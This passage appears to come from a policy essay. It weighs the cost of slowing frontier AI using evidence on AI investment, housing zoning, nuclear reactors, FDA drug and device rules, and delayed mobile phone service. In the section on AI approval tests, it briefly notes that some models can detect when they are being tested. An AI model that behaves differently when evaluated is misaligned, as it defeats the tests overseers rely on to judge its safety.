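If investors are already putting too much money into AI, slowing down might save some of it. Redwood calculates that the revenue AI companies earn from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the planned spending. She thinks this is possible, but only if AI disrupts existing businesses and jobs much more severely and quickly than it has so far. If it doesn't, companies are now building data centres that will never earn back their cost. If they spend $1 trillion a year and a fifth of it is wasted, stopping the waste one year earlier would save $200 billion. Companies would also have less debt when the market falls.

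Scarce capital, electricity shortages and local opposition to data centres all limit how fast companies can build. The investment strategist Ed Yardeni calls these limits "healthy for the durability of the AI boom", because companies that can't get everything they want have to choose their projects more carefully. Economists at the forecasting firm Oxford Economics argue that a slower build-out would also make phones and computers cheaper, reduce inflation and take some pressure off long-term interest rates, because data centres compete with consumers for chips.

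However, Yardeni is talking about limits that tighten gradually and affect the weakest projects first. Lenders, for example, refuse a neocloud with no customers before they refuse Microsoft. A ban on frontier training would stop good projects as well as bad ones, and would not stop a wasteful data centre that only ran existing models. Yardeni also warns that shares could fall further if any of the limits gets worse, since AI now drives so much of the growth in profits and GDP.

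The argument also requires someone to know that there is a bubble. Yardeni doesn't think the boom is over and expects chances to buy when investors are nervous. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* recalls many times in recent years when the boom seemed about to end and didn't. Anthropic's cash flow turned positive in the first half of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can make money from frontier models. If the spending turns out to be justified, a government that stopped it to prevent a crash would have caused the loss it was trying to avoid.

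If AI stocks are in a bubble, part of any crash that followed a slowdown might have happened anyway. Redwood expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 about 17 per cent below its October peak even if nobody restricts AI. If a pause began that year and the index ended it 25 per cent below the peak, people would probably blame the pause for the whole fall, but on Redwood's forecast the pause would have caused only about a third of it.

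Some kinds of slowdown would disrupt markets much less than others. If companies know about a limit years in advance, they can cancel data centres before they borrow the money. If the limit tightens in steps, lenders have time to find out which borrowers are in trouble, and if existing models stay in use, data centres can keep earning. The calls in September 2026 were for a slowdown of roughly this kind, and investors in most companies reacted calmly. McCluskey's pause is nearly the opposite, because it comes as a surprise at the height of a boom and leaves everyone unsure what comes next.

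A bubble is a weak reason to slow AI, because governments have better tools for dealing with one. They can make banks hold more capital against loans to data centres, or require companies to disclose their debts. These measures would reduce the damage from a crash whether or not anyone slows frontier AI development, and they would reduce the economic cost of a later slowdown.

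## Housing: the clearest case of rules judged excessive

Critics of regulation often cite housing as proof that cautious rules can do great damage unnoticed. Many economists think successful cities allow far too little building, and recent American presidents of both parties have agreed. The evidence is unusually good because hundreds of cities set their own rules and researchers can compare the results. Yet estimates of what these rules cost the United States range from about 0.02 per cent to 36 per cent of national output.

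### How the rules limit building

A zoning code divides a city into districts and sets what owners may build in each. As the D.C. Policy Center explains, it controls how tall a building may be, how far it must stand from the kerb, how much of the plot it may cover, and how large a plot must be to be built on. In many American suburbs the code allows only one detached house per plot, so an owner can't replace an old house with four flats, even if four families would rent them.

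Parking minimums raise the cost of housing less visibly. If a city requires 1.5 parking spaces for each new flat, and an underground space costs $40,000 to build, the rule adds $60,000 to the cost of every flat, including those whose tenants don't own a car.

Even a project that meets all the written rules may need a discretionary permit, which a planning board can refuse after hearing from the neighbours. The economist Edward Glaeser has written that in parts of America "it feels as if every neighbor has veto rights over every project". If a project needs five discretionary permits and has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting each, its chance of getting all five is 59 per cent.

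### Measuring the cost of a missing house

Glaeser and Joseph Gyourko developed the best-known measure of what these rules cost, the gap between the price of a home and the cost of construction plus land. If builders could build freely, competition would keep that gap small. When homes sell for much more than they cost to produce, builders have a reason to build more, so a gap that lasts for years suggests that something is stopping them.

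Land is expensive in popular places whatever the rules are, so the method needs a price for land without the right to build on it. Glaeser and Gyourko use what buyers pay for a slightly larger garden. The "zoning tax" on a house is then

house price − construction cost − (price of an extra square foot of garden × size of plot)

Suppose a house sells for $1 million and would cost $400,000 to build. It stands on 10,000 square feet, and buyers pay $20 for each extra square foot of garden. At that price the land is worth $200,000, and the remaining $400,000 of the sale price is the zoning tax. Without restrictions, the owner could sell half the garden to a builder, who would pay far more than $20 a square foot for a building plot. Owners would keep selling until land for building and land for gardens cost the same.

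*The Impact of Local Residential Land Use Restrictions on Land Values* (Gyourko and Krimmel, 2021) improved on this by using the prices builders paid for vacant plots in 24 American metropolitan areas between 2013 and 2018. It found that the typical zoning tax on a quarter of an acre was about $400,000 around San Francisco, between $150,000 and $200,000 in Los Angeles, New York and Seattle, and just under $50,000 in Boston. It was negligible in Atlanta, Dallas and Phoenix, although all three were growing fast. The tax was also higher where a separate survey found stricter local rules.

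Some economists doubt that the gap measures regulation. Cameron Murray objects that land can't always be usefully divided, since a strip of garden too small for a house is worth little even where the law would allow one. Bryan Caplan replies on the blog Bet On It that owners could clearly divide many large plots, and that minimum plot sizes are much of the reason land comes in such large pieces. *Quality, Inequality and Understanding Housing Markets* (Louie, Mondragon and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which land's share of a home's value can rise simply because incomes rise or a place becomes more attractive, even with no rules at all. The comparison between San Francisco and Dallas is therefore more convincing as a ranking than as an estimate of what regulation costs in dollars.

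### From expensive houses to lost output

A zoning tax mostly moves money from buyers to owners, but the country as a whole becomes poorer if high prices keep people out of the places where they would produce most. A nurse who would earn $90,000 in San Jose but can't afford to live there may take a $70,000 job elsewhere, and the country loses roughly $20,000 a year in output.

Hsieh and Moretti (2019), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, estimated these losses using data on 220 metropolitan areas from 1964 to 2009. The spread of wages between American cities doubled over that period, even among similar workers, which suggested that more and more people were working in the wrong place. Hsieh and Moretti calculated that if New York, San Francisco and San Jose had regulated building only as strictly as the median American city, American output in 2009 would have been 3.7 per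 cent higher, or 8.9 per cent higher assuming workers had no attachment to where they lived. The smaller figure, equal to $3,685 a year for the average worker, became one of the most widely quoted numbers in the debate over housing.

Hsieh and Moretti's study has not held up well. In 2021 Caplan noticed that its results contradicted one another, and Hsieh and Moretti confirmed the mistakes, according to Bet On It's *Hsieh-Moretti on Housing Regulation*. They had reported that looser rules would raise annual growth from 0.795 to about 1.08 per cent. Over 45 years that compounds to a gain of 14 per cent, not the 3.7 per cent they reported. By the same arithmetic, their 8.9 per cent estimate should have been 36 per cent. At that point, correcting the error seemed to strengthen the case against housing rules.

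Greaney (2026), in a comment published under the same title in the same journal, found more serious problems. When he corrected errors in the computer code, looser rules made the country poorer. The cause was the model's formula for house prices, in which

price in a city = a constant × (population)^γ

and γ (gamma) is higher where the rules are stricter. Takahashi (2025), in lecture slides on the dispute, shows that the results of this formula depend on the units in which one counts people. Take a city of 4 million in a country of 200 million, and suppose that looser rules cut γ from 0.5 to 0.25 while the constant and the population stay the same. If the economist counts people in millions, the price of a home falls by 29 per cent. If the economist counts single people, it falls by 98 per cent. And if the economist counts the city as 0.02 of the national population, which is how Hsieh and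 Moretti set up their model, the price more than doubles.

Greaney solved this by measuring each city against its own population in 1970, so that the units cancel out. Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* puts the resulting gain in output from looser rules at 0.02 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent in the original estimate. In the 2009 economy, that is about $3 billion a year instead of roughly $540 billion.

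Hsieh rejected the criticism in a negative referee report, which Bet On It published. According to Market Urbanism, he argued that Greaney ignored economy-wide effects that make the choice of units harmless. That would answer the complaint about units but not the one about coding errors, and a later test supports Greaney on units too. Guaitoli (2025), in *Modelling the Aggregate Effects of Housing Supply Policies*, reran the original formula and found that looser rules cut output by 0.34 per cent. Doubling only the assumed population changed the loss to 0.27 per cent.

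But Guaitoli thinks 0.02 per cent is the least the rules could cost. Greaney's version assumes that looser rules make it cheaper to house newcomers but not people already there. In practice, strict rules also seem to keep building firms small and inefficient, which makes every home more expensive. Allowing for this, Guaitoli estimates that relaxing the rules in the three areas would raise output by 0.20 to 0.85 per cent. A reader of Bet On It roughly calculated that output would rise by 0.25 per cent if 5 per cent of Americans moved and each produced 5 per cent more.

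All of these versions leave out the main reason to expect a large gain, which is that people learn from one another and start more businesses in big cities. Duranton and Puga's *Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications* (2023) builds its model around this effect. In the model, existing residents use planning rules to keep their city from growing, because growth brings longer journeys and more expensive housing. Relaxing the rules in seven large cities would raise output by 7.95 per cent, according to a machine-written entry on the Progress wiki, *Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications* (2026). An earlier version of the paper estimated that shrinking New York and Los Angeles to the size of Chicago would displace 18.9 million people and cut average real income by 3.4 per cent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Urban growth and its aggregate implications* (2020).

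| Estimate | Cities that relax their rules | Gain in American output |
|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and Moretti, as published | 3 | 3.7% (8.9% if people move freely) |
| The same, with growth compounded correctly | 3 | 14% (36% if people move freely) |
| Greaney | 3 | 0.02% |
| Guaitoli | 3 | 0.20% to 0.85% |
| Duranton and Puga | 7 | 7.95% |

The larger estimates may still be too high, because they treat the people who would move as similar to those already there. Market Urbanism doubts that the next 35 million people to settle around San Francisco would be as keen on technology as the first 5 million. It cites research that first attributed two-thirds of the wage differences between places to the kinds of people who live there, then lowered that share to about half in a later draft. A loss of between a few tenths of a per cent and a few per cent of output seems more likely than either extreme.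 Even half of 1 per cent of America's output today would be about $150 billion a year.

### What happened when cities loosened the rules

Auckland, New Zealand's largest city, offers a real test of looser housing rules, which models of hypothetical cities cannot provide. In 2016 it upzoned about three-quarters of its residential land, letting owners build more homes on the same plot. A building boom followed, much of it in terraced houses.

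The economists Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy and Peter Phillips compared permits for new homes before and after the reform, in the upzoned parts of Auckland and in areas where the rules had barely changed. They estimated that the reform led to roughly 22,000 extra permits in five years, equal to about 4 per cent of the city's homes. Some builders might have moved projects into the upzoned areas from elsewhere in the city, which would exaggerate the effect. The economists found that this could explain away the result only if, without the reform, building in the other areas would have run at more than four times its earlier trend.

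To estimate the effect on rents, Greenaway-McGrevy built a "synthetic Auckland", a weighted mix of other New Zealand towns whose rents had moved like Auckland's before 2016. Six years after the reform, rents for three-bedroom homes in Auckland were 22 to 35 per cent lower than in the synthetic city.

Murray and another economist, Tim Helm, dispute the evidence on construction. Permits were already recovering from a slump before 2016, and the two argue that the effect disappears under a different but reasonable assumption about how that recovery would have continued. Low interest rates also set off a building boom across New Zealand. These points weaken the estimate of 22,000, though a national boom doesn't by itself explain why so much of the building happened where the rules had changed. The rent figures depend on other towns being a fair comparison, and rents there may have risen for unrelated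 reasons.

Smaller reforms have done less. A study of American cities by researchers at the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, found that loosening the rules increased the number of homes by only about 0.8 per cent within three to nine years. Four economists have criticised its methods, and Stacy, Freemark and Lo (2026) defend the study in *Reply to “A Critique of an Urban Studies Article”*. A city that permits four flats on a plot may get hardly any new flats if it keeps its parking minimum and height limit.

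### The dissent from San Francisco

The most serious challenge to the usual view is *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth* (Louie, Mondragon and Wieland, 2025). When incomes in a city rise, people want more and better housing. If the usual view is right, this demand should lead mainly to new homes in lightly regulated cities and mainly to higher prices in strictly regulated ones. The paper tested this on American cities between 2000 and 2020, using four standard measures of how hard it is to build. For the same growth in income, prices and the number of homes rose just as much where building was easy as where it was hard. The results were the same for rents, for the years back to 1980, and for the jump in demand that remote work caused during the pandemic.

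In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), Louie and colleagues report that real house prices rose by 2.4 per cent a year in San Francisco, where real income per person rose by 2.2 per cent, and by 1 per cent a year in Houston, where it rose by 0.83 per cent. Prices grew slightly faster than incomes in both cities, as one would expect if the two cities' housing markets responded to demand in the same way.

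Critics soon objected. Michael Wiebe argued that the test can't identify what it sets out to measure, a criticism that Econlib welcomed. Salim Furth pointed out that a city's total income depends on its population, which depends on how much housing the city allows. In *Response to Furth (2025)*, Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025) reject this and get the same result from income per person alone. Murray and Helm observed that everyone seemed to read the paper in line with what they already believed.

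Louie and colleagues accept that more homes mean lower prices, and that rules can matter a great deal within a neighbourhood. They claim only that existing measures of regulation don't explain why some metropolitan areas became expensive faster than others. The rules may matter little at that scale, or the measures may be poor. Almost every city may also have restricted building to a similar degree, and a comparison between cities can't detect an effect they all share. The paper therefore weakens estimates that depend on differences between cities, including Hsieh and Moretti's, more than it weakens the general case for reform.

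### How far opinion and law have moved

Louie and colleagues, who describe themselves as dissenters, write that most people in the field now regard limits on supply as an important obstacle to affordable housing, perhaps the most important. After another economist suggested that a paper by Howard and Liebersohn could count against deregulation, they wrote in *Reply to Jason Sorens on Housing Supply Deregulation* that nobody should read it that way.

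Politicians have moved in the same direction. President Trump's first administration set up a council to remove regulatory barriers to affordable housing. President Biden's administration proposed grants for places that allowed denser building and gave the subject a chapter in the 2024 *Economic Report of the President*. Minneapolis voted in 2018 to allow up to three homes on plots previously limited to one. A Californian bill to stop cities from blocking dense housing near public transport failed that year, but a similar one passed in 2025 and took effect in July 2026. Most American cities still have zoning codes, and many require a hearing before anyone can build a block of flats.

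### What carries over to AI

People who oppose slowing AI can fairly conclude from this history that a restriction can do lasting harm without anyone protesting. The people who would have lived in homes that were never built rarely know what they lost, like patients whose drug comes late. Most of them live elsewhere and can't vote in the city whose rules kept them out.

The lesson about veto points also applies to AI. If a new AI model needed approval from five agencies, each of which could refuse it for its own reasons, even a model that all five thought was probably fine might never be released. Auckland's reform changed what owners could build without special permission, rather than urging officials to approve more projects. A comparable AI rule would set out in advance which tests a model has to pass and guarantee approval if it passes them. Such a rule would be harder to write than a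 height limit, because evaluators still disagree about how to measure a model's safety and some models can detect when they are being tested.

Housing also differs from AI in who gains from restrictions. Homeowners benefit from limits on building because scarcity raises the value of their homes. A family that paid $1 million for a house with a $400,000 zoning tax in its price stands to lose much of that $400,000 if the city abolishes the rules. Hsieh and Moretti trace the restrictions to this private interest. A licensing system that only the leading AI companies could afford would protect those companies in a similar way. But a limit on frontier training would restrict the leading companies themselves, and investors in chipmakers and laboratories would have strong reasons to oppose it. These companies and investors are richer and better organised than the people whom housing rules keep out.

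The possible harms of housing and AI differ even more. Too many flats on one street may bring noise, shade and crowded schools, but no single building threatens the whole country. Evidence that planning boards are too strict is therefore of little use in deciding how strictly to regulate frontier models. It is more relevant to ordinary uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, where a mistake is local and a firm can switch the system off.

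Housing rules became expensive because they stayed in force for decades while the cities around them changed. Hsieh and Moretti's figures, whatever their faults, cover 45 years of restriction. The housing record therefore supports concern about permanent limits on AI but provides little evidence about short delays.

Economists studying housing had half a century of data and good records of prices and wages from hundreds of cities, yet their most famous estimate shrank by a factor of more than a hundred when someone checked it. Researchers who try to measure the cost of slowing AI will have only a handful of companies to study and no way to observe what would have happened without the slowdown. Any single figure, from either side, therefore deserves about as little trust as the 3.7 per cent estimate did. Requiring a regulator to publish what its rules cost would still be useful, since a rough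 number is harder to ignore than none.

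## Nuclear power, medicines, telephones and crops

Builders have long known how to make housing, but frontier AI models are new, so technologies that were new when regulators restricted them may offer a closer comparison. Economists have tried to estimate the losses from restricting nuclear reactors, medicines, mobile phones and genetically modified crops. In each case, critics reply that the technology would have been late or expensive under almost any rules.

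### Why American reactors became so expensive

Anyone who builds a reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also inspects the construction. The rules raise costs mainly by causing delays. If a requirement changes during construction, the builder has to redraw plans, tear out finished work and keep paying staff and lenders while the plant earns nothing.

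Most machines get cheaper as companies make more of them, but American reactors became more expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) studied 107 plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most common designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

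To find out why, Eash-Gates and colleagues examined detailed accounts for one Westinghouse design from 1976 to 1987. The reactor design hardly changed, but the cost of a plant rose quickly, and 72 per cent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering offices, site supervision and temporary buildings. A government database from 1988 lists the causes as the spread of safety rules and codes, constant redesign, rework, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and the low morale that all of these produced.

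The containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside a nuclear plant during an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017. About 30 per cent of the rise came from safety checks that interfered with work on site. Roughly another 30 per cent came from research and redesign, which were partly aimed at safety, and the remaining 40 per cent or so came from other losses of productivity, such as crews waiting for tools and materials. Regulation therefore explains roughly 30 to 60 per cent of the increase, depending on how much of the redesign one attributes to it. The share for a whole plant could be quite different, because the containment building is only 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's cost.

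Poor productivity is the strongest rival explanation. In one survey, workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because of bad management and poor planning. At two recent projects, in Georgia and South Carolina, crews placed concrete 8 to 13 times more slowly than industry guidelines assume. Regulators did not require such slow work, although strict quality checks probably made it worse.

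### What accidents did to the industry

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but it changed the economics of every plant then under construction. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* compares 91 American reactors with 66 French ones. The American reactors unfinished in 1979 took about 13 to 17 years to build and cost up to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 prices, while French costs rose much less.

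Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries and concluded that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive. If that is right, something specific to the United States drove up costs there, and regulation is an obvious possible cause. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* notes that about a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

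Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that these figures are overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion in labour and materials, spread evenly over the construction period, and the builder borrows at 8 per cent. With interest, it costs $6.1 billion if construction takes 5 years and $9.4 billion if it takes 15. The overnight cost is $5 billion in both cases, so it leaves out much of the harm caused by delay. Koomey and colleagues also accuse the Lovering team of selecting data to suit its case and including misleading figures for early experimental reactors. There are few independently checked costs for China, Japan and South Korea, where builders seem to have done best.

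The timing also makes it hard to blame the accident at Three Mile Island alone. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) finds that costs stopped falling and began rising in the late 1960s and 1970s, before the accident. American utilities had begun cancelling reactors by the mid-1970s, as electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected. Lang estimates what the world lost by comparing the actual history with one in which the early trends continued. This estimate is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast, because few technologies keep getting cheaper at their early pace for fifty years.

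Germany offers a much cleaner estimate because its government closed working reactors. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, it shut down about half of the country's nuclear capacity and set a date for closing the rest. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly data on power plants to estimate how each would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The economists first put the annual cost to society at about $12 billion, then at €3 billion to €8 billion in the published version. Most of this cost comes from deaths caused by air pollution.

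The closures also removed a small risk of a terrible accident, but Jarvis and colleagues found that this risk would have to be far greater than the usual estimates for the closures to be worthwhile. A better defence of the closures is that Germany could have closed its coal plants first, so part of the cost comes from its energy policy as a whole. The last three reactors shut in April 2023.

American policy has moved towards faster and cheaper licensing of reactors. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to lower its fees for advanced reactors, speed up its reviews and avoid limiting nuclear energy unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. These changes may shorten the wait for a licence, but they don't directly speed up construction,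 where crews have placed concrete 8 times too slowly.

Both accidents support Leicht's worry that a frightened government will adopt a bad rule. Germany closed its reactors after an accident in Japan. The American record also suggests that a strict but stable rule may be cheaper for an AI developer than a milder one that keeps changing. A training run takes months, while a reactor can take a decade to build, so a developer has less to lose if the rules change partway through. But the data centre used for the training takes years to build, often with borrowed money.

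### The drug law that followed thalidomide

The United States changed its drug law because of a disaster it had mostly avoided. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around the world, mainly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept it off the American market because she thought its maker had not tested it enough.

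Even so, Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that the company had given more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors as an "experimental" drug. About 20,000 patients took them, and ten babies were born with deformities. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

Under the 1938 law, a company only had to show that a drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. The 1962 law required the company to get permission before testing a drug on people and then to prove in well-controlled trials that it worked. The drug maker Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages of paperwork for a new product in 1958 and about 72,000 pages for an anaesthetic ten years later. Testing also delayed patients' access to useful drugs, and the expense made some drugs not worth developing.

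In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the first serious attempt to add up the law's costs and benefits. He counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) a year before the law and 16 after. To estimate the benefit, he asked how much money doctors had wasted on drugs that didn't work. If false claims had fooled doctors, sales of a new drug should have fallen as they learned that it didn't work as claimed. But demand four years after launch was about the same as at the start, so Peltzman concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent.

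| Peltzman's estimate for consumers | Per year |
|---|---|
| Less money spent on ineffective drugs | +$100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | −$300 million to −$400 million |
| Less competition and higher prices | −$50 million |
| Net effect | −$250 million to −$350 million |

Peltzman also thought the country would probably be better off if it accepted a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major drugs sooner, though he admitted this was speculative.

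At hearings in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson pointed out a serious weakness in Peltzman's test for waste. Nelson named a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly use it. If doctors keep prescribing a useless drug for years, its sales stay steady and the test finds no waste. The FDA argued that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman replied that "important" was a matter of opinion and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant drop.

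William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the United States with Britain, where drug rules were looser. Between 1962 and 1971 British patients got many drugs earlier than Americans did, and Seidman reports Wardell's conclusion that the extra side effects in Britain were small compared with the benefit. The FDA at first denied that the United States lagged, but later retracted the denial. Part of the problem was one official who distrusted drug companies and could block heart drugs. The agency approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972.

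One of the British heart drugs in this argument was practolol, which Peltzman mentioned at the hearings. In 1975 its maker withdrew the tablets from general use because they had damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings. The American delay protected patients there from that harm, although nobody knew about it when the drug was held up. A few such cases don't overturn Wardell's comparison, but they show that it can take years to tell whether a particular delay was a mistake.

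More recent evidence also supports lighter rules in some areas. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that easier approval of generic drugs, especially after 2016, brought more competitors and lower prices. Easier approval also discouraged some innovation, but the gains to consumers were larger. The same paper finds that the fast approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

### How much proof a drug should need

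Peltzman asked whether the whole law was worth having. A more practical question is how strong the evidence for each drug should be. The usual standard allows a 2.5 per cent chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculate what that chance should be for different diseases. Their method resembles the comparison of false alarms and missed harms, but uses patients' health instead of dollars.

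An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the details. For each disease, the regulator chooses the size of the trial and the pass mark so as to minimise

½ × (chance that a useless drug passes) × (harm from its side effects)
+ ½ × (chance that a working drug fails) × (harm from the untreated disease)
+ the harm done to patients while the trial runs

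The two halves mean that a drug is as likely to work as not when the trial begins. On a scale from 0 for perfect health to 1 for death, the side effects of a useless drug score 0.07. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, ten times as much, so rejecting a drug that works is by far the worse mistake for that disease. Prostate cancer, which patients often survive, scores only 0.05.

| Disease | Best chance of letting a useless drug pass | Patients needed in each half of the trial |
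|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% | 2,414 |
| Usual standard, with a 90% chance of passing a drug that works | 2.5% | 1,345 |

By this calculation, the usual standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases in the study and too lax for the other 5. Isakov and colleagues later gave a range of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

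The high figure for pancreatic cancer depends heavily on assuming that half of the drugs work. If only one in ten did, the formula would give a threshold of about 4 per cent instead of 28, because most of the extra drugs approved under a looser standard would be useless. The calculation also leaves out what patients and insurers would spend on them. And if companies knew that a weak drug had a one-in-four chance of passing, they might submit more weak drugs. The case for matching the standard to the disease is still strong, but the right standard for each disease is much less certain than the table suggests.

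The FDA is moving slowly in this direction. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which let researchers combine a new trial with earlier evidence to estimate how likely a drug is to work. According to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), the agency had issued similar guidance for medical devices in 2010 but not for drugs. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a commentary, notes with some disappointment that the first approach in the guidance still bases the standard for success on the usual chance of approving a useless drug. So a company may be able to run a smaller trial, but the guidance doesn't lower the standard for drugs meant for dying patients.

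### When regulators loosened the rules for devices

Regulators have relaxed the rules for some medical devices and left the rules for similar ones alone, which allows a comparison that the debate over drugs mostly lacks. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest, usually have to provide clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. Makers of Class II devices need only show that the device is similar to one already on sale, which costs $24 million on average and takes ten months. Most Class I devices need little more than registration.

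In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared medical device types that the FDA moved to a lower regulatory class with similar types that it did not. When devices such as soft contact lenses went from Class III to Class II, patents and applications for new products rose by 140 to 315 per cent. The companies with the least experience of the FDA responded most. When simpler devices such as ventilator tubing went from Class II to Class I, 72 per cent more new firms entered, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell by 32 per cent.

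More surprisingly, the simpler devices also seemed to become safer, with hospitalisations linked to them falling by 61 to 71 per cent. Rogers attributes this to the threat of lawsuits. Makers of Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by showing that they had followed the FDA's rules, and they lost that defence when the rules no longer applied. Large firms improved safety most, since small ones could escape large damages by going bankrupt. In 2015 the FDA relaxed the rules for another group of devices, whose makers had already lost this legal protection, and safety did not change.

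The safety result is the weakest part of the study. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a critique of an earlier version, points out that the FDA's injury database changed a great deal in the 1990s, when many of these devices moved class. Hospitals began reporting to it in 1991, distributors in 1993 and manufacturers in 1996. If few injuries reached the database before the rules changed, comparing the two periods reveals little about safety. Fiedler accepts that the choice of class can have big effects on patents and on who enters the market, but doubts that other Class III devices would respond like the ones the FDA chose to move.

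Rogers puts the benefit at about $53 million a year for each device type and suggests when to relax the rules. On average, moving a device type from Class III to Class II no longer made it more dangerous once the type had existed for about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the figure was 63 years. Nobody should apply those numbers to AI, because software changes much faster than spinal implants. The pattern is still relevant, because the gains came from relaxing rules for products whose faults engineers already understood, and a frontier model is among the newest of its kind. The study supports reviewing AI rules as models age, but it gives little support for releasing new models without review.

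### Pricing the late arrival of the mobile phone

The studies of drugs and devices infer the cost of delay from changes in innovation. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, instead estimates the cost of one product's late arrival. His method is the closest economists have to a template for estimating the cost of delaying an AI model.

Engineers at Bell Labs, part of the telephone company AT&T, had mobile phone networks ready by the early 1970s, but Americans could not buy the service until late 1983. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which controls the radio spectrum, could not decide who should run it. AT&T wanted a single provider in each city, and its rivals wanted to keep AT&T out. Customers in Japan and Scandinavia got the service first, on equipment that AT&T had invented.

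Voice messaging is a form of answering service run by the telephone company. AT&T asked for permission to offer it in 1981, but the FCC refused because it feared that AT&T would use income from ordinary telephone bills to subsidise the new service. The court that broke up AT&T then banned its former local companies from offering such services. The court lifted that ban in March 1988, and the FCC began approving the companies' plans the same year. The companies introduced the service in 1990, five to seven years late by Hausman's estimate.

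Nobody can observe what people would have paid for something they could not buy. Hausman's solution is to treat a missing product as one whose price is so high that nobody wants it. He calls the lowest such price the virtual price. When the product goes on sale, the price in effect drops from there to the actual price, and buyers gain the difference. Some would have paid almost the virtual price and gain a lot, while others would have paid barely more than the actual price. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the average buyer gains half the difference:

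consumer surplus = ½ × number of buyers × (virtual price − actual price)

The virtual price comes from the price elasticity, which is the percentage of buyers who leave when the price rises by 1 per cent. On a straight line, the gap between the virtual and actual price is the actual price divided by the elasticity. The formula then becomes

consumer surplus = total spending ÷ (2 × elasticity)

For voice messaging, Hausman compared prices and sales in 18 states and found an elasticity of 1.61. The average price was $8 a month, so the virtual price was about $5 higher, or about $13. With 16 million subscribers, spending was about $1.5 billion a year, and the formula gives a surplus of about $480 million.

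A straight demand curve probably gives too low a figure, because a few customers would pay far more than $13. A small business that would otherwise need a second telephone line might pay $25. Hausman therefore prefers a curve with the same elasticity at every price, which raises the estimate to $1.27 billion. The estimate depends heavily on the curve's shape because there are no data on demand at prices that were never charged.

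Mobile phones make the problem worse. Hausman found an elasticity of only 0.51, so doubling the price would have driven away far fewer than half of the customers. On a curve with that elasticity, people would spend ever more as the price rose, and the surplus would be infinite. Hausman cut the curve off at the price of 1985 and got $49.8 billion a year. The straight line gives

½ × 42 million subscribers × $97 a month × 12 = about $24 billion a year

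where $97 is the gap between the virtual price and the average bill of about $49.

Hausman calls the $97 gap the virtual price, which seems to be a slip. He then argues that $97 must be too low, since some customers were already paying $125, and uses $125 to raise his lower estimate to $31 billion. But the straight line reaches zero demand at about $146. If $125 were the most that anyone would pay, the gap would be $76 and the surplus about $19 billion. The lower estimate should therefore stay at $24 billion, with a wide margin of error from about $8 billion to $40 billion.

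To price the delay, Hausman asks what Americans lost in 1983 because mobile phones had not already been on sale for ten years.

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year, in 1994 dollars |
|---|---|
| Same price and number of users as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher and half the demand | $16.7 billion |

The middle figure equals $24.3 billion in 1983 dollars, or about 0.7 per cent of that year's output. Hausman thinks the whole delay cost close to $100 billion. As a simple check, a yearly loss that rose steadily from zero in 1973 to $16.7 billion in 1983 would total about $84 billion, which is similar to his figure.

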